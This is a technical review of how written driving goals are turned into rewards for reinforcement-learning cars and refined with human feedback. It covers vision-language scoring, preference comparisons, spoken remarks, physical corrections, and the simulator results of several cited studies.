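# Human feedback for refining language-specified rewards in driving agents

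## Driving goals written in words, and why they need correcting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each step a number, and training adjusts the program to raise the total. For self-driving cars, engineers have mostly written that rule by hand, combining terms for speed, lane position and collisions. More recent work starts from an ordinary sentence, such as "drive smoothly and keep well clear of roadworks", uses a language or vision model to turn it into a score, and in some cases changes the score after people have seen the driving. Nearly all of this work has used simulators. Where people took part, they were usually small groups watching video clips or using a gaming wheel.

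### One car and its reward

In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and their set-up is typical enough to explain the vocabulary. At every time step the car receives an *observation*, which consists of a bird's-eye map of the road and surrounding traffic, the car's own steering angle, throttle and speed, and the next 15 points of its route. It responds with an *action*, which is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. One number turns the wheel, from full left to full right, and the other opens the throttle when positive and applies the brake when negative. The simulator then advances one step, and the car receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. The run ends if the car hits something, strays more than 3 metres from the centre line of the road, or spends more than 90 seconds below 1 km/h.

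The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the car observes into steering and speed. Training improves it by trying actions, recording the rewards that follow, and making the better-scoring actions more likely. What training maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the drive, because a good move often costs something at first: braking early for a lane closure loses a little progress now and may avoid a crash later. Most systems shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

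return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a crash penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full size.

In this arrangement, only the reward specifies the purpose of the drive. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they checked. They point out that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises. Two rewards can rank the same policies in different orders, and training on the wrong one produces an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

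### Why "drive safely" is harder than "put carrot in bowl"

A *language goal* is a sentence stating how the car should, or should not, drive. A *language-specified reward* is a reward signal that a computer calculates from one or more such sentences. These rewards have worked well in robotics, on tasks like "put carrot in bowl" (an example from Huang and colleagues). A camera image can show a carrot in a bowl, so a program can compare the robot's current image with the sentence and raise the reward as the match improves.

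Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) observe in *LORD* that there are infinitely many ways to keep safe, so the phrase "drive safely" gives a model no particular scene to compare with the road. They instead scored the car on how far its situation was from "a collision is happening", which anyone can picture. This covers crashes but leaves most of good driving unstated. Driving also has no moment of completion. In the simulator of Huang and colleagues, the program assigns another route when the car reaches its destination, and the run continues.

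*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that good driving depends on region, weather and road type, among other things, and that a driving reward has to settle conflicts between its objectives. Knox and colleagues list the people with a stake in the drive, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and regulators, whose interests carry different weight in different places, even for the same car. They also list what can matter in a drive, including progress, travel time, fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and passenger comfort. An instruction such as "Drive smoothly and keep well clear of roadworks" covers perhaps two or three of these considerations.

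Writing a longer sentence would help with whatever the rider thinks of in advance, but much of what people know about driving is tacit. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. It also argues that language models can fill in a good deal of common sense that nobody wrote down. That seems right up to a point, since a model hardly needs telling that hitting a worker is bad. Common sense is less help in working out how many metres "well clear" means to this rider, or how much jolting she would accept to get that distance. Human feedback is promising because people who cannot specify good driving can still judge it when they see it, a point *REvolve* builds on.

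### Three routes from a sentence to a reward

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text, including computer code. A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text. Researchers have used these models in three ways to turn a language goal into a reward.

A vision-language model (VLM) converts the written goal and the current image of the road into two lists of numbers. The more similar the lists are, the higher the reward. If the text describes something to avoid, such as a collision, greater similarity lowers the reward.

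In one approach, engineers choose *reward features*, which are measured quantities such as distance to cones. A model then uses the rider's words to give each feature a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adjusts such weights from speech and steering together. *Drive My Way* (2026) maps a style instruction and the driving context to the parameters of a reward that combines safety, efficiency and comfort.

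An LLM can write the reward as executable code from a description of the task and a list of the variables it may use. In the work of Hazra and colleagues, people then compare the resulting driving, and the LLM rewrites the code based on their judgements.

The method used to turn a written goal into a reward determines which mistakes people can correct later. When a VLM scores how closely the driving matches the goal, someone can reword the goal but can't separately adjust how much distance to cones counts in the similarity score. Weights are easy to read and quick to change, but they can only rebalance what the engineers decided to measure. When the reward is a program, someone can add a new term at any time, provided the variable it needs is among those available to the program.

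### The loop

The work follows a cycle that begins when a rider or developer states a language goal. One of the three routes turns the goal into a reward. Training finds a policy that earns a high return on that reward, and the policy drives. People may then react by choosing the better of two pieces of driving (a *preference comparison*), making a spoken remark, or intervening on the wheel or pedals while the car drives itself (a *physical correction*). Their reaction leads to a *revision*, which is one change to a goal, a weight or a reward program, and the cycle continues with the changed reward.

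The length of the cycle varies widely. Hazra and colleagues train a new policy for every candidate reward program, which takes about two days of computing per round. Abi Nader and colleagues skip that training by using a planner instead of a learned policy. At each time step, it plans the path that scores best under the current weights, so a revision can take effect while the car is still beside the cones. This doesn't show how well such quick revisions would suit a policy that needs retraining. Some systems leave people out of the cycle, and Huang and colleagues present not needing human feedback as an advantage of theirs.

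### Objectives, instructions and policies

A revision makes a lasting change to the objective, whereas an instruction such as "Turn left here" applies to one junction and doesn't need to be stored once the car has turned.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give this difference a mathematical form. Their example is mushroom picking. An *instruction* names an action (pick that one) and so supplies a piece of a policy. A *description* gives information about the reward (blue ones are bad). Suppose the learner will make H choices after hearing a single utterance. The value of the utterance to a helpful speaker is then

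(1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × average value in future situations.

With H = 1, only the present choice counts, but with H = 10, nine tenths of the value lies in situations the speaker cannot yet see. In simulations of speakers across 84 starting situations, instructions did best at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones, because a description still applies when the mushroom in question is absent. The simulated learner picked one of three mushrooms at a time and never had to steer anything, so the result applies to driving only by analogy. The analogy is fairly persuasive, because a car that hears one remark about roadworks may pass hundreds of sites afterwards.

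Other systems follow single instructions. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that passengers' instructions measurably changed the path a driving model planned. The effect depended on how clear the instruction was, how the passenger phrased it, and whether it referred to something identifiable in the scene. Vague wording therefore causes problems for single instructions too, but those problems end with the manoeuvre, whereas a misunderstood objective affects every later drive.

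An instruction for the moment is easy to confuse with a general rule. "Slow down!" could mean now, or whenever workers are nearby. Sumers and colleagues have the listener infer both what the speaker values and how far ahead the speaker is thinking, which works better than assuming the wrong horizon.

People can also correct the policy without changing the reward. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes driving research in which a person takes over the car during training, so that the agent learns what to do in situations where it had failed, and another system that translates voice commands into actions for the car. A takeover looks the same as a physical correction from the driver's seat, but systems use it differently. One system copies the steering, while another, like that of Abi Nader and colleagues, treats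 the steering as evidence about what the rider wants and changes the reward weights.

Comparing the return of a drive that people prefer with that of the drive the policy produced often shows whether the reward or the policy needs fixing. If the preferred drive has the higher return, the reward ranks the two drives correctly and the policy needs more or better training. If the policy's drive has the higher return, the reward needs revising, because further training would only reinforce the policy's behaviour. Behaviour that scores well on the reward but fails to do what people wanted is called *reward exploitation*.

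### A rider, some cones and three mistakes

Suppose a rider says "drive smoothly and keep well clear of roadworks". The system sets up a reward with two features, smoothness and distance to the nearest traffic cone, and picks a weight for each. At a roadworks site, the car holds its lane and passes the cones with little room. It drives past several workers on foot without slowing, and just after the last cone it passes close to a parked digger. The rider is unhappy, and the reward is wrong in three separate ways.

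**A wrong trade-off** explains the behavior around the cones. Suppose both features are scored from 0 to 1, with these invented values: holding the lane gets 0.9 for smoothness and 0.2 for distance, while moving over gets 0.6 and 0.8. If smoothness has a weight of 3 and distance a weight of 1, holding the lane wins by 2.9 to 2.6. With equal weights, moving over wins by 1.4 to 1.1. The two options tie when smoothness has twice the weight of distance.

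A preference comparison suits this mistake. If the rider watches both manoeuvres and prefers the wider one, the ratio she wants is below 2 to 1, assuming she answered carefully. One answer does not show how far below, so the system would need more comparisons. A physical correction gives more detail, since the rider steers to about the distance she likes. However, Abi Nader and colleagues warn that physical corrections often change several features at once. The remark "further from the cones" gives the direction of the change but not its size.

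**A missing consideration** explains why the car didn't slow down for the workers. The rider wanted it to slow down near people on foot but never thought to mention it. The reward doesn't measure speed near people, so passing them at full speed carries no penalty. A spoken remark is the most direct remedy because it can specify what is missing, as in "slow down when there are workers". A physical correction is risky. When the rider brakes, the only feature that registers the change may be smoothness, which drops, and a system limited to its two features could infer that she cares less about a smooth ride. Preference comparisons can show that something is missing, but not what it is. If people consistently choose one of two clips that the reward scores equally, they care about something the reward doesn't measure.

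**A misread word** explains how the car treated the digger. The rider said "roadworks" and meant the whole site, but the system measured only the distance to the cones. The same reading would make the car swing wide of a cone that a shopkeeper has put out to save a parking space. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because a heavier weight on distance to cones also keeps the car further from the shopkeeper's cone. Steering away from the digger gives the system little information either, because the car's distance to the nearest cone may hardly change. A comparison helps only if the two clips differ in how the car treats the digger, and somebody has to suspect the misreading before building such a pair. The rider can correct it by saying "the digger is part of the roadworks", but her words have to be specific. Abi Nader and colleagues give the example of "Stay away!", which is ambiguous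 when a cone and a puddle are both nearby.

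## What people can tell the system, and what each answer reveals

The rider who disliked how her car passed the cones could choose the better of two clips, tick a comment on a form, rate the ride as it happens, say what was wrong, or take the wheel. These responses take different amounts of effort and help correct different parts of the reward. The mathematics is most developed for preference comparisons, such as choosing between two clips, and several of the other methods use it too.

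### Choosing between two rides

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks people to compare clips of driving because they often find it difficult to demonstrate the driving they want, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, or to say how many points a manoeuvre deserves. Choosing the better of two clips requires neither skill, only the time to watch both and a moment to decide.

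To learn from the choice, a system needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two rides, then

P(rider prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the difference in rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The result is a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts which driving people prefer.

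The cones example shows that one answer can provide little information. A rider who weights smoothness three times as heavily as distance favours holding the lane, and a rider with equal weights favours the wider pass, each by a gap of only 0.3. Under the model, either rider therefore has just a 57% chance of choosing her favourite. If the system considers the two kinds of rider equally likely and the rider picks the wider pass, the probability of equal weights rises from 50% to only 57%. If all the weights were ten times larger, the gap would be 3 and the probability would rise to 95%. The overall size of the weights therefore also reflects how reliably the rider is expected to answer.

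The model makes several assumptions:

- The rider judges a clip only by the reward collected during it.
- Her errors depend only on the difference in reward, so two dull clips are as hard to tell apart as two near-crashes with the same gap.
- One fixed reward lies behind all the answers. Tiredness, a change of mind and disagreement between people all look like noise.

Under this model, comparing clips of equal length also cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every time step. As Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the constant changes both clips' total rewards by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the best policy may change. In their example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gains a point per step instead, the best policy never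 reaches the goal. The opposite could happen in a driving simulator where a collision ends the run. If the learned reward is negative at nearly every step, crashing early may give a higher total reward than driving on.

### Do people judge the outcome or the driving?

Knox and colleagues also dispute the first assumption, that people judge a clip by its total reward. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before impact. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total reward, but the researchers suspect that most people would choose the second.

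Their alternative is based on *regret*, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best available driving from the same starting point. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the return that the best possible driving could still earn from that position. Suppose a safe position is worth 10, a position just before a crash is worth −40, and a scrape costs 5 (these values are invented). The first clip starts safe and ends in front of the wall, so its regret is 10 − (0 − 40) = 50. The second starts in a position worth 5, because the best driving from there takes the scrape and ends up safe. Its regret is 5 − (−5 + 10) = 0. The probability of a preference is again a logistic function, now of the difference in regret, and the clip with less regret is the likelier choice.

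To test the idea, the researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online. The participants compared short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers scored each model by its average loss on answers held back from fitting, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model predicts people's answers better, but neither model predicts a single answer well. When the researchers learned rewards from small portions of the data, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, but with larger portions both models always did.

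The evidence applies only partly to driving. Participants first learned the van's reward as amounts of money, so the experiment tested how people apply a known scoring rule, not how they express their own taste. Regret is also harder to compute because V changes with every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated it using a set of policies prepared in advance, which is easier on a small grid than in traffic.

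Clip design can avoid much of the problem. If both clips start at the same moment and end in equally good positions, the V terms cancel and the two models make the same prediction. A clip about roadworks should therefore run until the car is clear of the site.

### Choosing which question to ask

A system learns slowly from comparisons because it has to recover a continuous function of many variables from two-way answers, as Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Each answer supplies at most one *bit* of information, enough to halve the possibilities. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely sets of weights would take at least ten perfect answers.

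In *active query selection*, the computer chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative. Sadigh and colleagues generated new pairs, with other vehicles moving around the car, and chose the pair expected to remove the largest volume of candidate reward weights. In a simulated driving task, this method approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose pairs or did not generate new ones.

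Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. Two identical rides achieve the best possible score under its formula, although comparing them teaches nothing. The method had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at some other pair. They proposed choosing the question with the largest *information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

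The second term is the rider's own uncertainty. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one that she puts smoothness first and one that she puts distance first. For a certain question, the first predicts "A" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Averaged together, they make A and B equally likely, so the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing which hypothesis was true would leave about 0.47 bits, since she would still give the less likely answer one time in ten. The answer therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information about her priorities, and hearing "A" raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%.

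If both hypotheses predict 0.5 for a question, its outcome is just as uncertain, at 1 bit, but knowing the weights would not reduce that uncertainty, so the information gain is zero. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score.

Questions with high information gain also tend to be easier for people to answer. Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations, one of a car, and with 12 people on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions easier in every setting. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the resulting reward produced. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand, which an ordinary rider would not have done.

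Two additions reduce the burden further. An "About Equal" button lets people decline to choose between rides they can't tell apart, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had it. The system can also weigh each question's value against the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes, and stop when no remaining question is worth asking.

Selecting questions this way depends on the model of how people choose. If that model is wrong about the rider, it will also be wrong about which questions she will find easy to answer. And if every candidate reward leaves out the parked digger, no selection rule will select a question about it.

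### Asking for the reason

A person who has just chosen a clip usually knows something about why they chose it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds *feature queries*, which ask about the features behind the choice. The method treats both the choices and these answers as noisy evidence about the weights. In simulation, it learned faster than with comparisons alone. The researchers then ran a laboratory study of driving style.

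The feedback form used by Hazra and colleagues pairs comparisons with comments that the rider can tick. If she chooses a pass that is both wider and slower and ticks "distance to cones", the system can attribute her choice to the distance rather than the speed. Ticking a box takes seconds, but she can only tick what the designer listed, and an empty box could mean that she was satisfied, didn't notice or didn't bother.

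A rider who can speak freely isn't limited to a list of options. She can mention workers in one sentence, even if nobody has prepared a box for them. But the system then has to interpret what she says. "That was horrible" reveals little beyond dissatisfaction, while "you were too fast past the workers" identifies speed as the problem and where it occurred. The system can't tell from either comment how much slower would be enough.

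A *comparative remark*, such as "more gently than that", identifies a feature of the ride just finished and the direction in which to change it. A system can treat the remark as a preference for an imagined ride that is gentler but otherwise the same, and apply the Bradley-Terry model to the real and imagined rides. But a gentler ride may also take longer or pass closer to the cones, and the rider hasn't said whether she would accept that.

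Opposing remarks can at least set limits on the distance she prefers. If she says "further away than that" after a pass at 1 metre and "not that far" after one at 3 metres, her preference lies between the two. Trying the midpoint each time would narrow the 2-metre range to 25 centimetres after three more remarks. By then the differences may be too small for her to notice, which would make her answers less reliable.

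### Combining words with comparisons

A system can use a person's words to make a first estimate of the weights, then refine it with comparisons. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein built such a system in *MAPLE* (2025) and tested it on choosing routes, not on steering a car. Each route has scores for ten concepts, including safety, speed and scenery, and the system estimates the weight a person gives each one.

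1. The person describes what she wants. An LLM reads the description and proposes several sets of weights.
2. These proposals become a *prior*, which is a probability for every possible set of weights before any comparison. Weights close to the proposals receive a higher probability.
3. The system ranks pairs of routes by how uncertain their comparison appears. An LLM goes down the top of the list, using the person's earlier remarks about difficult questions, and stops at the first pair it judges she can answer.
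4. The person picks a route. She may also explain why or say that the question was too hard.
5. The system updates its beliefs and returns to step 3.

The update in step 5 is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(weights | words, choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights | words)

The Bradley-Terry model provides the first factor and the LLM provides the second. If the LLM interprets "I'm in no hurry" as a low weight on speed, the person can correct it by choosing faster routes a few times. The process continues until the questions run out or the person is satisfied. Because the weights belong to named concepts, the person can check them. Mahmud and colleagues contrast this with methods that make behaviour depend directly on the words, and they count Tien and colleagues' work on comparative language among those methods.

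With five pieces of feedback on routes, a baseline that used only comparisons predicted 79% of unseen preferences. MAPLE, which also used language, predicted 85% to 88%, depending on the LLM. The extra penalty of the chosen routes, calculated with the person's true weights, was 0.66 for the baseline and 0.22 for MAPLE with GPT-4o, the best model. The baseline's accuracy approached MAPLE's as the number of comparisons grew, so language helped most at the start. Language could also make the results worse. In a second test, with a simulated household robot, GPT-4o-mini inferred badly wrong weights for some instructions, and the extra penalty was 3.90, compared with 1.40 for the baseline.

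The comparisons may have contributed less than the design suggests. The relative weights MAPLE gave to different concepts hardly changed as answers arrived, and Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the comparisons mainly adjusted the overall size of the weights. But multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which of two routes scores higher, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the LLM's reading of the instruction.

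The ranking in step 3 can favor useless questions. It scores a question by the probability of the less likely answer, averaged over the candidate sets of weights. In the worked example, the question with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.1, while the useless question with two predictions of 0.5 scores 0.5 and ranks higher. The results are consistent with this, since about 64% of randomly chosen route questions were answerable but only 43% of the top-ranked ones were. The LLM's check raised that to 58% and improved accuracy, so it was worthwhile, though a better ranking might have left it less to correct.

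No people took part in these experiments. The researchers generated instructions for the route task from 100 templates and simulated the answers. The simulation marked a question as too hard whenever the two routes were too similar on the simulated person's most important concepts. Real riders may find questions hard for other reasons.

### Rating the drive as it happens

A person can score the driving continuously instead of waiting for a clip to end. In *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019) first considered a slider from −1 to 1 but decided it was unintuitive. If a car leaving the road began to turn back, the rating would have to jump from very bad to slightly good.

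The critic had a steering wheel that did not affect the car. The critic turned it left if the car should have been steering further left, and right if it should have been steering further right. A program converted this turn, c, into a score. If the turn was very small or in the direction the car was already steering, the score was 1 − |c|. Otherwise, it was −|c|. For example, when the car was steering left, a turn of 0.3 to the left scored 0.7, and a turn of 0.3 to the right scored −0.3.

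The training data came from an hour of human driving in a simulator, including 40 minutes of deliberate swerving and drifting to the side. A policy that learned to copy well-rated steering and avoid badly rated steering stayed on the road more than 1.5 times as long as one that learned only from the well-rated steering. The task was only lane following, and the method trained a policy without producing a reward.

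In a less successful attempt that is more relevant to rewards, they trained a second network to predict the critic's score from the camera image and the steering angle, then picked the steering with the best predicted score. It did worse, apparently because the network had learned to recognise bad positions and largely ignored the steering. Running ratings have a basic ambiguity, since a low score beside the verge may refer to the car's position or to how the car is responding. A reward that confuses the two could penalise a good recovery.

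Running ratings also require a passenger's attention throughout the drive. Beck and colleagues correctly note that giving them takes no extra time, but the passenger can't look at her phone while doing so.

### Taking the wheel

A physical correction shows the system a path the rider prefers to the one the car was following, but not why she prefers it. To make a correction, she has to be alert and within reach of the controls.

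A takeover, in which the user drives for a while, is imprecise feedback. It shows that the car's driving had become unacceptable to her, but she may have tolerated it for some time before acting. The absence of a takeover is weak evidence of approval, since she may have been distracted or unsure whether to interfere. Once she takes control, she demonstrates how she drives, which may not be how she wants the car to drive her.

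Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that difference with 15 students. Each first drove a simulated route using a gaming wheel. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the route, driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own, and another student's. They did not know that one style was theirs, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make it harder to recognise.

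Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four tasks. On average they preferred more defensive driving, measured by quantities such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. People seemed to want a car that drives the way they think they drive. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style correctly.

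With so few students, the average should be treated with caution, and the pattern did not hold on every task. The difference was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On one task, several students drove more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. One student complained that a ride gave other cars too much room, without realising it was a replay of the student's own driving.

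Even so, the result is a problem for any system that copies a rider's steering into its objective. A takeover beside the cones is good evidence that the car was too close, but weaker evidence that she wants the car to pass at the same distance and as sharply as she did. Comparisons made from the passenger's seat are more direct evidence of how she wants the car to pass.

### Watching a ride and feeling one

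Most of these passengers watched simulated driving and never moved. In the study by Basu and colleagues, students sat at a table in front of a projection screen, and the researchers warn that the lack of motion may have affected the students' sense of speed. One student, who had said beforehand that they enjoyed the feeling of acceleration, complained that it was missing. Bıyık and colleagues also collected their driving comparisons in a simulation, with a simple two-dimensional car.

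Video probably distorts some features more than others. A viewer can see how much room the car leaves beside the cones, but may barely notice a jerk on the brakes that a passenger would feel. For a goal such as "drive smoothly and keep well clear of roadworks", video comparisons may therefore make smoothness look less important than it would feel in the car. Fear could shift the balance back towards distance, since a gap that looks adequate on a screen may not feel adequate at full speed. Researchers could measure how far the learned weights shift by having the same people compare the same two manoeuvres on video and as passengers.

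## Scoring camera images against a written goal, and correcting the score

A rider's answers help only if they can change the reward. When a VLM scores how closely the view of the road matches a sentence, a rider who dislikes the result can ask for different sentences, a different balance between them, or changes to the speed and lane measurements that engineers usually add.

### How a picture and a sentence become a number

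Most of these systems use CLIP, a VLM from 2021. One *encoder* turns the image into a list of numbers, and another turns the sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures adjusts both encoders until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists and mismatched pairs produce different ones. In VLM-RL, Huang and colleagues used a version trained on 2.32 billion pairs of images and English text, and left it unchanged while the car learned to drive.

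Each list can be treated as an arrow, and *cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows line up:

similarity = (image · sentence) / (length of image arrow × length of sentence arrow)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With lists of two numbers, an image at (3, 4) and a sentence at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A sentence at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the same image. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and the simplest reward is the similarity at each time step.

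This score reflects what CLIP learned from captions, not how safe the driving is. An image can match "a car is driving safely" just because it shows a car on a road.

### Undesired and desired sentences

Ye and colleagues avoided the vagueness of "drive safely" by describing a collision instead, and set the reward to

reward = 1 − similarity(image, undesired sentence)

They tested this in Highway-env, a simple motorway simulator that draws cars as coloured rectangles seen from above. Because CLIP might not recognise rectangles as cars, they pasted in realistic car pictures. They used "White car collides with a blue car" as the undesired sentence and, for comparison, trained another agent to match "White car drives safely."

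In the densest traffic, which neither agent had encountered in training, the agent with the undesired sentence survived 11 of 17 runs and the agent with the desired sentence survived 5. This supports describing the crash rather than the desired outcome. But an agent that earned a fixed reward for each step it survived completed 9 of 17 runs, so the sentence may have added little to the incentive to survive.

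The weakness of the approach became clearer when Huang and colleagues trained a car in CARLA on the same kind of reward. In testing, the car averaged 0.17 km/h and completed no routes. A stationary car looks nothing like a collision, so it can collect the reward without moving.

VLM-RL uses two sentences, which Huang and colleagues call a *contrasting language goal*. The desired one is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the undesired one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The score is

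score = α × similarity to desired sentence − β × similarity to undesired sentence

Both weights must be positive and add up to 1. Huang and colleagues set each to 0.5 for simplicity and did not fit them to anyone's preferences.

With both sentences, the car completed 93% of its test routes, compared with 77% with only the undesired sentence and 75% with only the desired one. In one side collision, the similarity to the desired sentence barely fell, but the similarity to the undesired sentence rose sharply, so the combined score correctly dropped.

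### The score sets a target speed

VLM-RL does not pay the car the score directly. It first limits the score to the range from −0.03 to 0 and stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the result by the car's maximum speed to get a target speed. The reward is

reward = speed match × lane centring × heading × stability

where speed match = 1 − |speed − target speed| / maximum speed. The other three factors also lie between 0 and 1. They measure how near the car is to the centre of the lane, how well it points along the road, and how steady its position in the lane is. A separate bonus rewards success at the task.

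Suppose the maximum speed is 30 km/h (an invented value). A score of −0.015 is halfway along the range, so the target is 15 km/h. A car doing 15 km/h has a speed match of 1, and a car that is stationary or doing 30 km/h has a speed match of 0.5. If the score is −0.03 or lower, the target is 0 and the best response is to stop.

Multiplication prevents the car from making up for poor lane-keeping with a good speed. It also means that the sentences determine only how fast the car should go, which is a narrower role than the formula for the score suggests. A car that slows to the target speed is not penalized for being in a low-scoring place.

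Suppose a rider wants more room beside roadworks, so an engineer changes the undesired sentence to "a car is driving close to traffic cones". Near the cones, the score falls and so does the target speed. The car can earn the full reward by passing slowly at the same distance, and the lane-centring factor penalises it for moving over. The rider would probably get a slower pass rather than more room. To get more room, engineers would have to relax the centring factor beside cones or make the score a direct part of the reward.

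### Results in CARLA

Huang and colleagues trained every method in one simulated town with 20 other cars, for a million steps and with three random starting points. They then tested each on 10 set routes. VLM-RL completed 93% of the routes, compared with 83% for the reward program that Hazra and colleagues had developed from human feedback and 73% for the best hand-written reward. VLM-RL also completed 70% to 100% of routes in four towns it had not trained in.

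The paper's abstract reports a 10.5% lower collision rate and 104.6% more completed routes. Both figures come from training, and they appear to use different baselines. The first matches a comparison with the program from Hazra and colleagues, and the second matches a comparison with a version of the collision-only reward that also rewarded speed. At the end of training, 68% of VLM-RL's episodes, which could run to 3 kilometres, still contained a collision.

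It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the sentences. Four other VLM rewards, which lacked VLM-RL's speed and lane factors, left the car almost motionless. Tests that removed one sentence show that the second sentence helps, but they kept the other sentence and the speed and lane factors. A car with those factors and a fixed target speed would have been a useful comparison.

The traffic was also easy. It had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the system did not consider traffic lights.

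### Adding descriptions of the scene

The two sentences in VLM-RL stay the same throughout training, and each score uses a single image. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, argue that this misses risks that develop over time, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. They keep the original score and add a second one:

1. A fast object detector checks the front camera for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal.
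2. If it finds one, a slower VLM receives several recent frames and writes a description, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead".
3. CLIP compares the latest camera image with that description, which takes the place of the undesired sentence. The desired sentence stays the same.
4. The system adds the result to the original score and sets the target speed from the total.

The slower VLM runs only during training, on stored driving data, so the finished policy doesn't have to wait for it. Calling it on every frame lowered the success rate from 57% to 30% in a single training run. The researchers attribute this partly to warnings about empty roads, such as "A vehicle might suddenly appear".

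For the comparison, the researchers retrained the earlier methods in traffic with 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. The table shows the share of test routes that agents trained with each reward completed in the two studies.

| Reward | Cars only | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collision sentence only (Ye and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| VLM-RL | 93% | 40% |
| DriveVLM-RL | – | 57% |
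| Program from Hazra and colleagues | 83% | 40% |
| Hand-written sum of speed, collision, lane and steering terms | 8% | 50% |

DriveVLM-RL came first, but its results varied by about 15 percentage points between training runs, so its lead over the hand-written reward is uncertain. The hand-written reward went from 8% in the easier traffic to 50% in the harder traffic, which is a reason to distrust small differences in either column.

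DriveVLM-RL also averaged more collisions per test run than VLM-RL (0.20 against 0.10), although its collisions happened at much lower speeds. VLM-RL failed on 60% of routes but had few collisions, so most of its failures must have had another cause, such as getting stuck or leaving the lane. In towns outside the training set, DriveVLM-RL completed about 6% of routes and VLM-RL about 7%.

Another experiment shows how the wording of a goal can limit a reward. The researchers removed the penalty for collisions and let the run continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Over training, VLM-RL hit these road users about 608 times on average and DriveVLM-RL about 476 times. The fixed sentences in VLM-RL mention only car accidents. DriveVLM-RL's added descriptions helped, but Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it evidence that the car learned a predictive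 sense of safety, because 27% of DriveVLM-RL's episodes still included at least one of these collisions at the end of training.

In the roadworks example, the detector would respond to workers on foot, even though the rider never mentioned them. It would miss cones and diggers, which are not on its list.

### Asking a language model to judge each action

An LLM can also score the driving without comparing images. In *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a program describes the traffic in Highway-env to GPT-3.5, including the speeds and distances of nearby cars and whether a lane change is safe. GPT-3.5 then chooses one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. One part of the reward is 1 if the car chose the same action and 0 otherwise. The system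 combines this with rewards for safety and efficiency.

The trained car sped up in 84% of its actions when the instructions put efficiency first, 10% when they stated no style, and under 1% when they put safety first. A rider's remark could be added directly to such instructions. For example, "slow down when there are workers" would need no new formula as long as the traffic description mentions workers.

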